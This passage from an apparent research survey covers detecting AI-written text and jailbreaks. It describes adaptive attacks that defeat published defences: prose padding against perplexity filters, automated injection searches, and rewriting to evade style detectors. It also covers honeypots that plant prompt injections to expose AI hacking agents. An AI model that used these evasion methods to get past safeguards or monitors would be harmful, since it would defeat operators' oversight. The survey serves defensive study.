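Detectors of AI text start from this second difference. The crudest ones use the same probabilities as the perplexity filter but flag text with low perplexity instead of high. They can wrongly flag human prompts, because people also write predictable sentences such as "Translate this into French."

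Better-known detectors therefore compare the text with some alternative. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them work. DetectGPT (2023) makes many copies of a text, each with small random changes, and calculates how probable each copy is. A model probably chose wording close to the most probable available, so most changes to its text make it noticeably less probable. Copies of human text tend to be closer in probability to the original.

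Fast-DetectGPT avoids the slow step of scoring many altered copies of a text. It leaves the text as it is and compares each token with the others that the model might have put in the same place. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 90% and "stream" 10%. A single "stream" doesn't show who wrote the text, but a writer who keeps choosing the 10% options is probably a person.

Binoculars uses two related models. It measures how surprising the text is to one model, then divides by how surprising the other model's predictions are to that same model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. A paragraph about an obscure chess opening will be surprising no matter who wrote it, but the predictions for it are likely to be surprising too, so the division removes much of the effect of the subject.

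These methods don't need training on labelled human and machine text, but they do need a model to supply the probabilities. The defender usually doesn't know which model wrote the text and has to use a stand-in.

Work from 2026 adds a different clue. Chatbots begin as base models, which companies train simply to continue text, and further training then teaches them to answer requests. Bao and colleagues argue that text from a chatbot still looks like an answer after someone removes the question. Their detector, EchoPrompt, puts a generic introduction in front of the text, stating that an AI assistant wrote what follows in response to a user. It then calculates

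average of [log p(token, given the introduction) − log p(token)],

where the first probability comes from a chat model and the second from the base model it grew out of. Ordinary fluency raises both probabilities and mostly cancels out. A high score means that the text is much more probable as an assistant's answer than as text in general.

On three public collections, EchoPrompt had an average AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.901 for Binoculars and 0.896 for Fast-DetectGPT. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 82% of machine texts on average, but only about 70% in two of the collections. These figures are for one pair of stand-in models from the Llama family. When Bao and colleagues switched to a smaller pair from the Qwen family, EchoPrompt's average AUROC fell to 0.717 and Binoculars' fell to 0.701. A defender who picks a poor stand-in could lose most of the detector's benefit without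 knowing it.

EchoPrompt could plausibly work on machine-written prompts, since these are usually also answers, given by a model that was asked to write a prompt. But Bao and colleagues did not test this, and the introduction they chose describes the text as an article, a continuation or an answer to a question. AUROC fell to 0.825 on text from a mixture of older models and models without chat training, which is consistent with their explanation of what the detector picks up.

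*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) recalibrates the scores of older detectors. For DetectGPT, this raised the average share of machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate from 38% to 76%. On GPT-4 text, the share rose from 22% to only 46%. Recalibration made one of the crude probability-based detectors worse on GPT-4 text.

These averages also leave out much of the text that people and models write together. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) covers Chinese text in which a model filled gaps or rewrote passages, as well as text written entirely by a model. A detector based on token probabilities was 52% to 59% accurate when limited to 1% false positives. Allowing more false positives would let the detector flag text on weaker evidence, but it would not restore evidence that the collaboration had removed.

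### Short texts

Short prompts may be the biggest practical obstacle for a filter that reads prompts. EchoPrompt's AUROC was 0.989 on texts of 321 to 360 words, 0.931 on texts of 81 to 120 words, and 0.758 on texts of 40 words or fewer. The last figure is an average over three stand-ins from the Llama family, which suited this detector best. Many prompts are shorter than 40 words, and harmful use does not require long ones. A distillation campaign, for example, can consist entirely of short questions.

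Rivera Soto and colleagues tested detectors on Reddit comments of 32 to 128 tokens. On unaltered machine text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.65 for one group of models and 0.71 for another, and Binoculars had 0.66 and 0.79. These scores are well below the averages that Bao and colleagues report for the same two methods on their main collections.

A detector of writing style did far better, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98. It uses a neural network from earlier work by Rivera Soto. The network learned from human writing to place texts by the same person close together, whatever their subject. The detector compares a new comment with 100 examples of machine writing and flags the comment if its style is close enough to theirs.

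The comparison favored the style detector, since the other two got no examples. Rivera Soto and colleagues checked for this by giving the same 100 examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and it reached AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.73. They also found that the style detector still worked when the examples came from a different model than the one under test. So style seems to carry information that token probabilities miss, even in texts of 50 or 60 tokens.

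It is less clear whether this would carry over to prompts. A one-line instruction leaves no room for the joking, complaining and rambling that a Reddit comment allows. But many jailbreaks run to several paragraphs of storytelling, which is much closer to the text these detectors handle well.

### Telling real prompts from AI-written ones

There is little direct evidence on prompts. Bao et al. and Rivera Soto et al. used general writing such as reviews, blog posts and comments. The closest thing to a direct test used people and general-purpose AI models as judges instead of dedicated detectors, and it aimed to find out how to write better test questions for measuring chatbots' political leanings.

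*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts from three sources. Some came from public logs of real chatbot conversations, and others from templates with a topic slotted in, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest, using detailed instructions and 20 real prompts as examples for each topic. Three people then looked at 120 sets, each containing one prompt of each kind on the same political topic, and ranked the prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them into a chatbot, with ties allowed.

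| Source of the prompt | Mean rank from people (1 is most human) | Share of first places from people | Mean rank from AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 1.25 | 39.2% | 1.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.26 | 36.1% | 1.56 |
| Templates | 1.53 | 24.7% | 2.26 |

People ranked the AI-written prompts almost as high as the real ones, and the templates clearly lower. Repetition also makes templates recognizable, but the people in this study saw each prompt only in its set of three. The guidelines listed clues to look for, such as casual language, typos and missing details, with a warning that these clues could mislead.

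The near-tie in the ranks does not prove that real and AI-written prompts are identical. The panel had only three people, and their agreement was low, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They told the two kinds apart somewhat better on prompts that ask for an opinion, where real prompts had a mean rank of 1.28 and AI-written ones 1.39. Claude also had unusually good guidance, and a chatbot told only to "write a prompt about immigration" may produce something easier to spot.

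Chalkidis also had three AI models do the ranking. Their rankings agreed with each other far more, at 0.65, and put the templates further behind. But the models ranked the AI-written prompts as more human than the real ones. This came mostly from requests for opinions, where they ranked the AI-written prompt first 59% of the time and the real one 26%. For requests for writing help and for information, they ranked the real prompt first more often. A filter built by asking these models which prompts look human would have caught the templates and let through the chatbot-written ones.

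Asking a chatbot directly whether a machine wrote something can go just as badly. Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to classify a balanced sample of human and machine Reddit comments. Its AUROC was 0.498, and 0.502 with 16 labelled examples in the prompt, both indistinguishable from guessing.

This experiment tested only one model, Qwen3-14B, on one kind of text, and larger models might do better. It does show that a model that can write fluent text can't necessarily recognise it. The style detector separated comments from the same collection almost perfectly, so the comments contained the information needed to tell them apart. Qwen3-14B did not use that information when asked, even when given examples.

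### Classifiers that judge purpose

Jailbreak classifiers, such as the filter that Piet and colleagues built, look for signs that a prompt's author wants the model to break its rules. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several of these classifiers on existing collections of prompts. The larger collection contained 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. Their best classifier was based on BERT, a small language model that can learn to sort whole texts into categories. It had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 98.3% of jailbreaks.

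In a harder test, Hawkins and colleagues removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and then tested the classifier on that type. It caught 96% of role-play jailbreaks and all of those that claim a special administrator mode. It did worst on appeals to ethics, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral thing to do, but still caught 92% of them.

The held-out types were probably not entirely new to the classifier. Hawkins and colleagues labelled only some of the jailbreaks by type themselves and used other classifiers, with a reported accuracy of more than 80%, to label the rest. Some examples of a held-out type may well have stayed in the training data under the wrong label. Several types also resemble each other, so training on prompts that ask a model to simulate being jailbroken should help a classifier detect administrator-mode prompts.

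The vocabulary of the jailbreaks is another reason for caution. Common keywords included "openai", "dan", "guidelines" and "jailbreak", so a classifier can do very well on a collection like this by learning how people on forums wrote jailbreaks in the early years of ChatGPT. The study also covered only English and left out gibberish strings, the one kind of attack that the perplexity filter handles well.

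Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, ran a more demanding test at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They picked 770 honest prompts from public-service chatbot traffic, including some commands that resemble attacks. GPT-4o wrote the 159 attacks using PAIR, an automated loop much like the one Yu and colleagues built, and often framed them as invented emergencies, fiction or academic research. It tuned the attacks against the chatbots, not the detectors.

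Le and colleagues compared small classifiers, larger models with special safety training, and general-purpose models that they prompted to act as judges. They report precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the share of attacks caught, from which one can work out the number of prompts behind each result:

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 159 | Honest prompts flagged, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|
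| PromptGuard, a small classifier | 25 (16%) | 37 (5%) |
| ProtectAI's small classifier | 63 (40%) | 133 (17%) |
| Qwen3Guard, a small safety model | 86 (54%) | 74 (10%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model | 117 (74%) | 15 (2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 138 (87%) | 30 (4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 146 (92%) | 37 (5%) |

PromptGuard and the Gemini 3 Flash judge raised the same number of false alarms, but Gemini caught almost six times as many attacks. Gemini was slower, taking about two seconds per prompt compared with 0.04 seconds for PromptGuard. GovTech uses the slightly weaker Flash-Lite judge for its chatbots. The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday traffic, because the researchers deliberately included honest prompts that look suspicious.

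Le and colleagues prompt the judge model to ignore any fictional, academic or technical framing and identify the core request. The model must then categorize the request, rate its potential harm, and critique its own first verdict before giving a final one. Saying that a request is "for a novel" does not help the attacker much if the judge has instructions to disregard that framing. Perplexity is also irrelevant here, because a harmful request is still harmful when it is written in smooth prose.

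These results look much better than Qwen3-14B's results at identifying machine text. The comparison is loose because the models and texts were different, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A request usually has to reveal at least part of its purpose for the target model to carry it out, but it doesn't have to reveal who wrote it.

The GovTech test is flawed as evidence about authorship because GPT-4o wrote every attack, while the honest prompts came from real chatbot traffic and were presumably typed mostly by people. A detector could have scored very well by recognising GPT-4o's style, even if it could not recognise jailbreaks. The Gemini judges probably did not do this, because they had instructions about purpose and were not trained on these prompts. But a classifier trained on data like this could easily learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing instead of attacks.

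To show whether a detector recognizes attacks or AI authorship, the test set would also need honest prompts written by AI models and attacks written by people. Of these, a detector that recognizes attacks should flag only the human-written attacks, while one that recognizes AI authorship should flag only the honest AI-written prompts.

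## Experiments in which the prompt's author adapts

In the GovTech test, GPT-4o tuned the attacks against the chatbots without receiving the detectors' verdicts. A real attacker whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again, and a program can repeat this for hours. An adaptive attack is one that its author designs or tunes against a particular defence. Many defences that do very well on fixed prompts do badly against adaptive attacks.

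### The cycle of adaptation

Suppose an operator trains a filter on last month's jailbreaks and puts it in front of a model. The old jailbreaks stop working, so attackers send variations, notice which ones get through and build the next batch from those. Eventually the attacks no longer look much like the filter's training examples. The operator then has to collect new examples, retrain the filter, check that it hasn't started blocking honest customers and deploy it again, after which the attackers start adapting to the new version.

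Attackers learn faster than operators. An attacker finds out at once whether each prompt passed, which is enough information to guide a search. The operator most needs examples of attacks that got through, but the filter did not flag those, so someone has to find them another way, such as by checking the model's answers for harmful content.

The attacker needs accounts, time and computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the attacker's computation in arithmetic operations, using the standard approximation that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to read a text of L tokens. The operator has to label data, retrain the detector and deal with false positives, which affect honest users even on days when nobody attacks.

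Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ran several rounds of this cycle in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, with the defence in the models themselves instead of in a filter. They wanted an indisputable safety rule, so they counted an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They then trained three small chat models never to write it.

| Latest move | How often the models avoided the word |
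|---|---|
| The researchers train the models to avoid "purple" | 100% on ordinary questions |
| A program searches for strings that defeat the trained models | 3.5% at most |
| The researchers retrain the models on ten such strings | 100%, even against new strings built to beat the earlier models |
| The program searches again, this time against the retrained models | 8.7% at most |

In each experiment, the side that moved last won. The designer of a defence has to choose a fixed rule before seeing the prompts it will face. The attacker can then test prompts against that rule and needs to find only one that the rule handles wrongly. The third row shows that defenders benefit in the same way when they move last. But an operator has to leave a filter running for days or months between updates, and an attacker can spend all of that time looking for a prompt that works.

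The defences did make attacks require more computing. For one of the models, a 20-token string and 100 rounds of search were enough before the safety training. Afterwards, the program needed a 300-token string and 2,300 rounds. If each round tested about as many candidates as before, the computing required rose on the order of a hundredfold by the 2NL rule.

### Perplexity filters against attackers who know about them

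Jain and colleagues ran an early adaptive test of the perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. They changed the GCG program to optimize its strings for low perplexity as well as for making the target model comply. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much low perplexity counted.

With a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the filter that scores whole prompts, but only about 20% passed the version that scores ten-token windows. At that weight, the attacks succeeded only about as often as the harmful requests did without the added strings, and at higher weights they succeeded even less often.

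Ten-token strings worked better than 20-token ones. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32%, and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 17%. So at most about a third of the ten-token strings could have done both. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter remained effective even against an attacker who knew everything about it, at least with the search programs of 2023. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where a program can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount. A text attack has to swap whole tokens, and the program could not find swaps that both passed the filter and made the attack succeed.

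A year later, Kim and colleagues beat the whole-prompt filter, which had blocked all of their original attack strings, by putting a long passage of ordinary prose in front of each prompt. This lowered the average perplexity and didn't require a better search program. The defence then succeeded on 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of prompts for the three models. Almost all the adapted attacks had lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test, and Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop them.

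This conclusion seems too strong. If the attacks all score below the natural prompts, a filter that also blocks text for being too ordinary would separate the two groups perfectly. The trouble is that the attacker can respond by adding less padding. Suppose a 20-token question has a perplexity of 30, the odd string after it has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 10,000, and the padding is very predictable, with a perplexity of 2:

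| Tokens of padding | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 548 |
| 40 | 33 |
| 300 | 4 |

A lower limit would catch the last prompt, but the middle one looks like an ordinary question. The windowed filter handles padding better because padding doesn't change the score of a window that the string fills.

A lower limit on perplexity would also block many honest people. Standard contract clauses, famous passages and company form letters all have low perplexity, so a lawyer who pastes in a contract for review could be blocked. So could people who write in short, common phrases, including many who are working in a second language, and anyone who had a chatbot tidy up their prompt. The filter might catch some fluent machine-written attacks, but to catch many, the limit would have to be well inside the range of normal writing. An attacker could get back above it by having the attack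 written with slang and a few typos.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The largest adaptive test so far covers much more than perplexity. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

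For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rate was originally reported as near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, and an automated search raised that to 96%. Circuit Breakers, another training-based defence, failed against every jailbreak goal in the test.

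The filters did somewhat better. In these tests, an agent did office tasks while reading material that contained an injection, and a search program had up to 800 tries to find wording that worked. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
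| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack and still failed in 71% of scenarios once the attacker could adapt. It was the most resistant of the four, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary work and hardly stopped anything either. The filters did slow the search down, though going from 13 tries to 46 matters little to a program. (The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.)

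Testing with fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability even when the model has no defence. The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model and 49% of the time with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would have raised these rates.

The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of the injections, and many of the successful ones looked like routine office notes. A filter that blocked notes like these would also block a good deal of real office mail. The researchers didn't run a detector of AI text on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. But the notes are often only two or three sentences long, and such detectors do poorly at that length. People also increasingly write real office notes with AI help, so many of the notes a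 detector flagged would probably be innocent.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write injections by hand. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the contestants, because as many as several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search program got only one run at it. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program, so the program was about as good as a skilled contestant.

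Most of the contestants' submissions failed. In the challenge that used PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind the filter. Attacks on several models succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so this probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried. Success rates per submission are therefore a poor measure of a defence in an open contest.

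### What regular retraining recovers

The filters in these experiments stayed the same while attackers adapted to them. An operator can also update the filter, and Piet and colleagues measured how much this helps as jailbreaks change. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts from February to December 2023, ordered by date. They trained a filter on the first month and compared versions of it at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

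Without updates, the filter caught 95.8% of jailbreaks overall and 94.5% in the last month. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.7%. Retraining worked equally well whether the labels for each week's prompts came from people or from the filter's own predictions.

The free labels worked only because the filter started from a full month of human-labelled data. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week instead, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% using its own labels. At 0.3%, it caught the following shares of jailbreaks:

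| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The filter's own verdicts | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

A filter that started from the same week and never changed caught 95.5%, so retraining every two months on the filter's own verdicts did not help. Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the prompts whose classification was least certain. Even when it started with a full month of labelled data, that filter caught at most 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% that a never-updated filter caught.

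These attacks changed slowly. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks, 3,000 are samples from 76 templates on one website, and much of the change over time came from some templates gaining popularity and others losing it. Piet and colleagues also left out attackers who know about the filter. Each attack that such an attacker got past the filter would be labelled as innocent in the next round of training, so the filter could learn to accept that type of attack. The researchers say this didn't happen in their data because the drift was gradual.

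The filter did much worse with a sudden change. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated attacks that were not in its training data, GCG and AutoDAN. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Their second check, which tests whether the suspect text makes a model answer other harmful questions, caught 79% and 51%. Weekly retraining therefore looks like a good way to keep up with jailbreaks that people share on forums, but there is much less reason to think it would keep up with a search program, which can produce a new kind of attack in an afternoon.

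### Traces of style

Another response is to look for features of text that attackers find hard to change. Rivera Soto and colleagues used Reddit comments, product reviews and blog posts to test whether writing style is such a feature.

They first trained language models to write text that Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on token probabilities, would rate as human. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing, because it now tended to rate machine text as more human than real human text. The AUROC of Binoculars fell just as far, although the training had not targeted it. The style detector's AUROC only fell from 0.97 to 0.96, and training directly against that detector also left it at 0.96.

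Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that this training failed because people write in many ways, and the models were trained to sound less like a machine without being given a particular person to imitate. An existing tool that copies a given writer's style reduced the style detector's score more, from 0.98 to 0.87. But the tool's output was clumsy in other ways, and Binoculars' score rose from 0.79 to 0.92.

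So they built a rewriting program that imitates a specific person from 16 samples of that person's writing, and trained it further to make its output hard to detect. On single texts, all nine detectors in the study performed close to chance against it.

The detectors' performance recovered when they could average their scores over several texts from the same source, as the many-samples theorem predicts. The results below are for blog posts, which averaged about 100 tokens. They use a stricter version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%, and guessing still scores about 0.5.

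| Posts averaged together | Unaltered machine text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Blogs were the easiest case for the defender, because the program had learned from Reddit comments. With ten texts, the score was only 0.676 for Reddit comments and 0.621 for product reviews. In the main experiment, which used older models, Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the rewritten Reddit comments as hard to detect even when they averaged up to 50. The scores also slightly overstate how well a defender would do, because each comes from whichever of the nine detectors did best at that sample size, and an operator would not know in advance which to use.

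Attackers can also make pooling less effective by rewriting in small pieces. When the program rewrote whole essays in one go, detectors separated them perfectly from human essays after pooling three paragraphs. When it rewrote each paragraph separately, the detectors' score was only 0.74 after pooling five.

The program takes 5.6 seconds per text on one high-end processor, about ten times as long as the simpler method of training a model against one detector. Rivera Soto and colleagues consider this a practical obstacle for attackers, but rewriting a thousand short prompts would take only about an hour and a half. Rewriting also changes the meaning slightly, which may be a bigger problem for a jailbreaker. A slightly changed product review is still usable, but a jailbreak may depend on exact wording, and the researchers did not test whether one still works after rewriting.

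The experiments also did not test any prompts. Short factual questions carry less style than blog posts, so an operator would probably have to pool more of them.

### How much access and how many tries

A common objection to adaptive tests is that they give attackers access and patience that real attackers don't have. Nasr and colleagues accept this description. They want to learn whether a defence can be beaten with any amount of effort, and they don't consider it secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Jain and colleagues think that assuming full access to a defence sets too high a bar in many settings, and they value anything that greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. The right standard depends on the harm. Raising an attacker's costs tenfold could be enough to end a spam operation, but a day's delay is little protection if a single answer could help someone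 make a biological weapon.

Some of the results depend on the attacker's access to the model. GCG requires access to a model's inner workings, and Jain and colleagues allowed it 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. An attacker can run it on a freely available model and try the resulting string on a commercial one, where some such strings have worked. In the "purple" experiments, one retrained model resisted the search until the researchers removed the formatting that normally separates the user's message from the model's reply, which customers of a chat service usually can't do. Padding a prompt with ordinary prose requires no access.

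In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which few real services would reveal. The success rates of 71% to 94% against filters depend partly on this information. People could beat the same filters without it, as the organisers didn't tell contestants that any defences might be in place. But contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which someone who hides text on a web page normally couldn't see.

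Tests of MELON, one of the 12 defences, give a rough measure of how much information about a defence helps an attack. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

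The number of attempts matters more for some models than for others. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated attack with ten attempts per goal reached 100% of its goals on the small model Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the improvement came between ten and 50 attempts. A limit of ten would have given the gpt-oss models some protection and the other two almost none. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of harmful requests, such as 90%, which would make these differences visible.

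The query limit can even decide whether a defence appears to work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defence that degrades a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. With one query per question, the defence cut the copy's accuracy by as much as 40%. When the copier could ask repeatedly, the loss shrank to a few percent. According to the paper, the stricter limit is unrealistic because honest customers would also ask again after a bad answer, and the service has to let them.

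Repeated attempts also expose the attacker. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI attacker tried to get malicious activity past an AI model that sorts security alerts. The attacker saw only the model's verdicts and had at most eight attempts per case. The paper notes that such probing is noisy and that defenders can treat the noise as a warning. But an operator sees only the attempts that reach its own system. Anyone can download PromptGuard and practise against it in private, so the first prompt the operator receives may already work.

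## Traps that make an attacking agent reveal itself

The detectors described so far judge a finished text, whose content its author controlled. With a trap, the defender sets up a situation that a person, a simple script and an AI agent are likely to handle differently, and then watches what the visitor does.

| Situation | Simple script | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server's output includes an instruction with an easy question in it | Ignores it | Can answer, but needs time to read and type | May answer within seconds |
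| Every folder contains more folders with promising names | Runs its fixed list of commands | Soon gives up | May keep searching |
| A form demands a paragraph explaining the request | Fails, or sends the same text every time | Writes slowly, or leaves | Writes a new paragraph in seconds |

Most of these traps are honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract and study attackers. They usually imitate ordinary servers, so the agent types commands into what looks like a normal computer. A few imitate services built for AI agents. These come closest to one AI addressing another, because the agent is writing to what appears to be another AI system.

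A filter on a chat service has to find a few attacks among millions of innocent prompts. A honeypot avoids this problem because hardly anybody has an honest reason to break into it. But nearly all its visitors are simple scripts, so AI agents are still rare, and the defender learns nothing about agents that never visit.

### The LLM Agent Honeypot

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes one of the first honeypots for AI agents. The honeypot builds on Cowrie, a free program that imitates a poorly protected server. Visitors log in over SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer by typing commands, and Cowrie returns plausible output and records everything they type.

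Reworr and Volkov added instructions addressed to language models to their honeypot's login greeting, the output of common commands and some of the files. One instruction is to run a made-up command that includes the name of the first US president, which a script that only tries passwords and installs malware can't do. If a visitor obeys, the honeypot then asks about the visitor's original instructions. This request comes later because it worked less often in tests on an agent running GPT-4o.

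People can also name the first US president, so Reworr and Volkov timed the answers. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people took several seconds. Most ordinary attack scripts are as fast as agents but can't answer the question sensibly, so the test looks for answers that are both quick and sensible.

Reworr and Volkov ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses in various countries for about three months, gave it names that suggested government systems, and listed it on search engines that hackers use. It recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and eight of them, about one in a million, looked like possible AI agents. One visitor followed the honeypot's instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its original instructions. Another also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably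 a person.

Eight cases are far too few to give an error rate. The true positive rate depends on how many agents visited, including any that ignored the instructions, and nobody knows that number. The false positive rate would be only one per million attempts even if all eight flags were wrong, so a low rate doesn't show that the flags are right.

The share of flagged visitors that really were agents would be a more useful number, but nobody has confirmed any of the eight. Even if seven had been confirmed, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 47% to more than 99%. If all eight had been, it would run from about 63% to 100%. The count also dates from late 2024 and early 2025, when far fewer people had capable agents.

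### Mantis and striking back

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis at about the same time. Mantis is designed to stop the agent as well as detect it. It places a decoy beside a server's real services, such as a file server that lets anyone in or a login page with a well-known security flaw. The decoy behaves normally until a visitor breaks into it, and the break-in is good evidence of bad intent. The decoy then adds instructions to its reply, formatted so that a person looking at the screen won't see them. A visitor that obeys them is therefore very likely to be a language model.

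The operator can use Mantis either to trap the agent in a maze of fake folders or to get it to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. Mantis creates the folders as the agent goes deeper, and the agents in the tests never turned back. Listing thousands of folders at each step also gave the agent's model far more text to read, which raised the attacker's bill.

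Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three practice machines from HackTheBox, a site where people learn to break into computers. They used three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each setup ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on six to ten of the ten runs for each setup. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis worked as intended about 95% of the time.

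All three machines were rated "very easy", which makes the test harder for the defender because an agent that can find the real flaw in five or six steps has less time to fall for a decoy. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without Mantis, so a failure with Mantis would have been little evidence that the defense worked.

Taking over the attacker's computer may be illegal, because laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally make no exception for victims who hit back. Attackers also often work through computers they have hijacked, so the defender may be breaking into another victim's machine. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical difficulties and kept their experiments on isolated systems. The maze of folders raises fewer problems because it only changes what the defender's own server sends. *Prompt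 Injection Defenses Against LLM Cyberattacks* (Schneier on Security, 2024) comments briefly that Mantis isn't the solution but could be part of one.

A year later, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented 15 techniques, most of which do not use prompt injection. Some make valuable files look uninteresting to a language model, and others send an agent into loops or persuade it to give up. One plants strings with unusual characters that people and language models read or copy differently. If a planted password like this later appears at a login page, the exact characters can show whether a person or a model copied it.

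The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the tests. A few of the techniques get the agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's computer, so the same legal objection applies. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assume that nobody steps in when the agent gets stuck, arguing that human help would defeat the purpose of a fast, automated attack. That is reasonable for someone attacking thousands of servers at once, but an attacker who is determined to get into one particular company can check on the agent now and then.

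### Making the agent write

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between researchers from Mantis and the LLM Agent Honeypot, describes a trap that doesn't depend on injected instructions. The title refers to a Bible story in which a speaker's pronunciation of one word gave away where he came from. The trap is meant to identify the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and runs its actions. The defender has only the requests and commands that reach the decoy, and can't question the agent or read its reasoning.

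The main trap imitates a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. It appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, a visitor has to go through several steps:

1. It opens a session by stating which model it runs on. The server refuses obvious placeholders and the names of retired models.
2. It requests the keys for one site.
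3. It writes a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each must be at least 80 characters long, and it can't submit the same text twice.
4. It receives the keys once the server has accepted the last text.

Real companies often require paperwork like this before they release credentials. It contains no instruction to abandon the agent's task, because writing it is a step towards the agent's goal. It also produces much longer writing samples than asking for the name of a president.

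The texts also allow a better timing test, which compares each text's length with the time taken to produce it. In one recorded run on an earlier version of the trap, the model Kimi-K3 took between three and nine seconds over most of its texts, so the older honeypot's 1.7-second test would have missed it. But one of those texts was 62 words long and arrived nine seconds after the previous request, which no person could do without pasting in prepared text.

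Another trap uses A2A, a protocol that AI agents use to send each other messages. It is set up to look like a company's change desk, where every message has to name the model that wrote it. The visitor submits a plan, a notice to the control room and other sections for review, and gets access to the keys once they are approved. A similar check on a real agent-to-agent service would also collect text from honest agents, which the experiments did not include.

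### How well a trap separates agents

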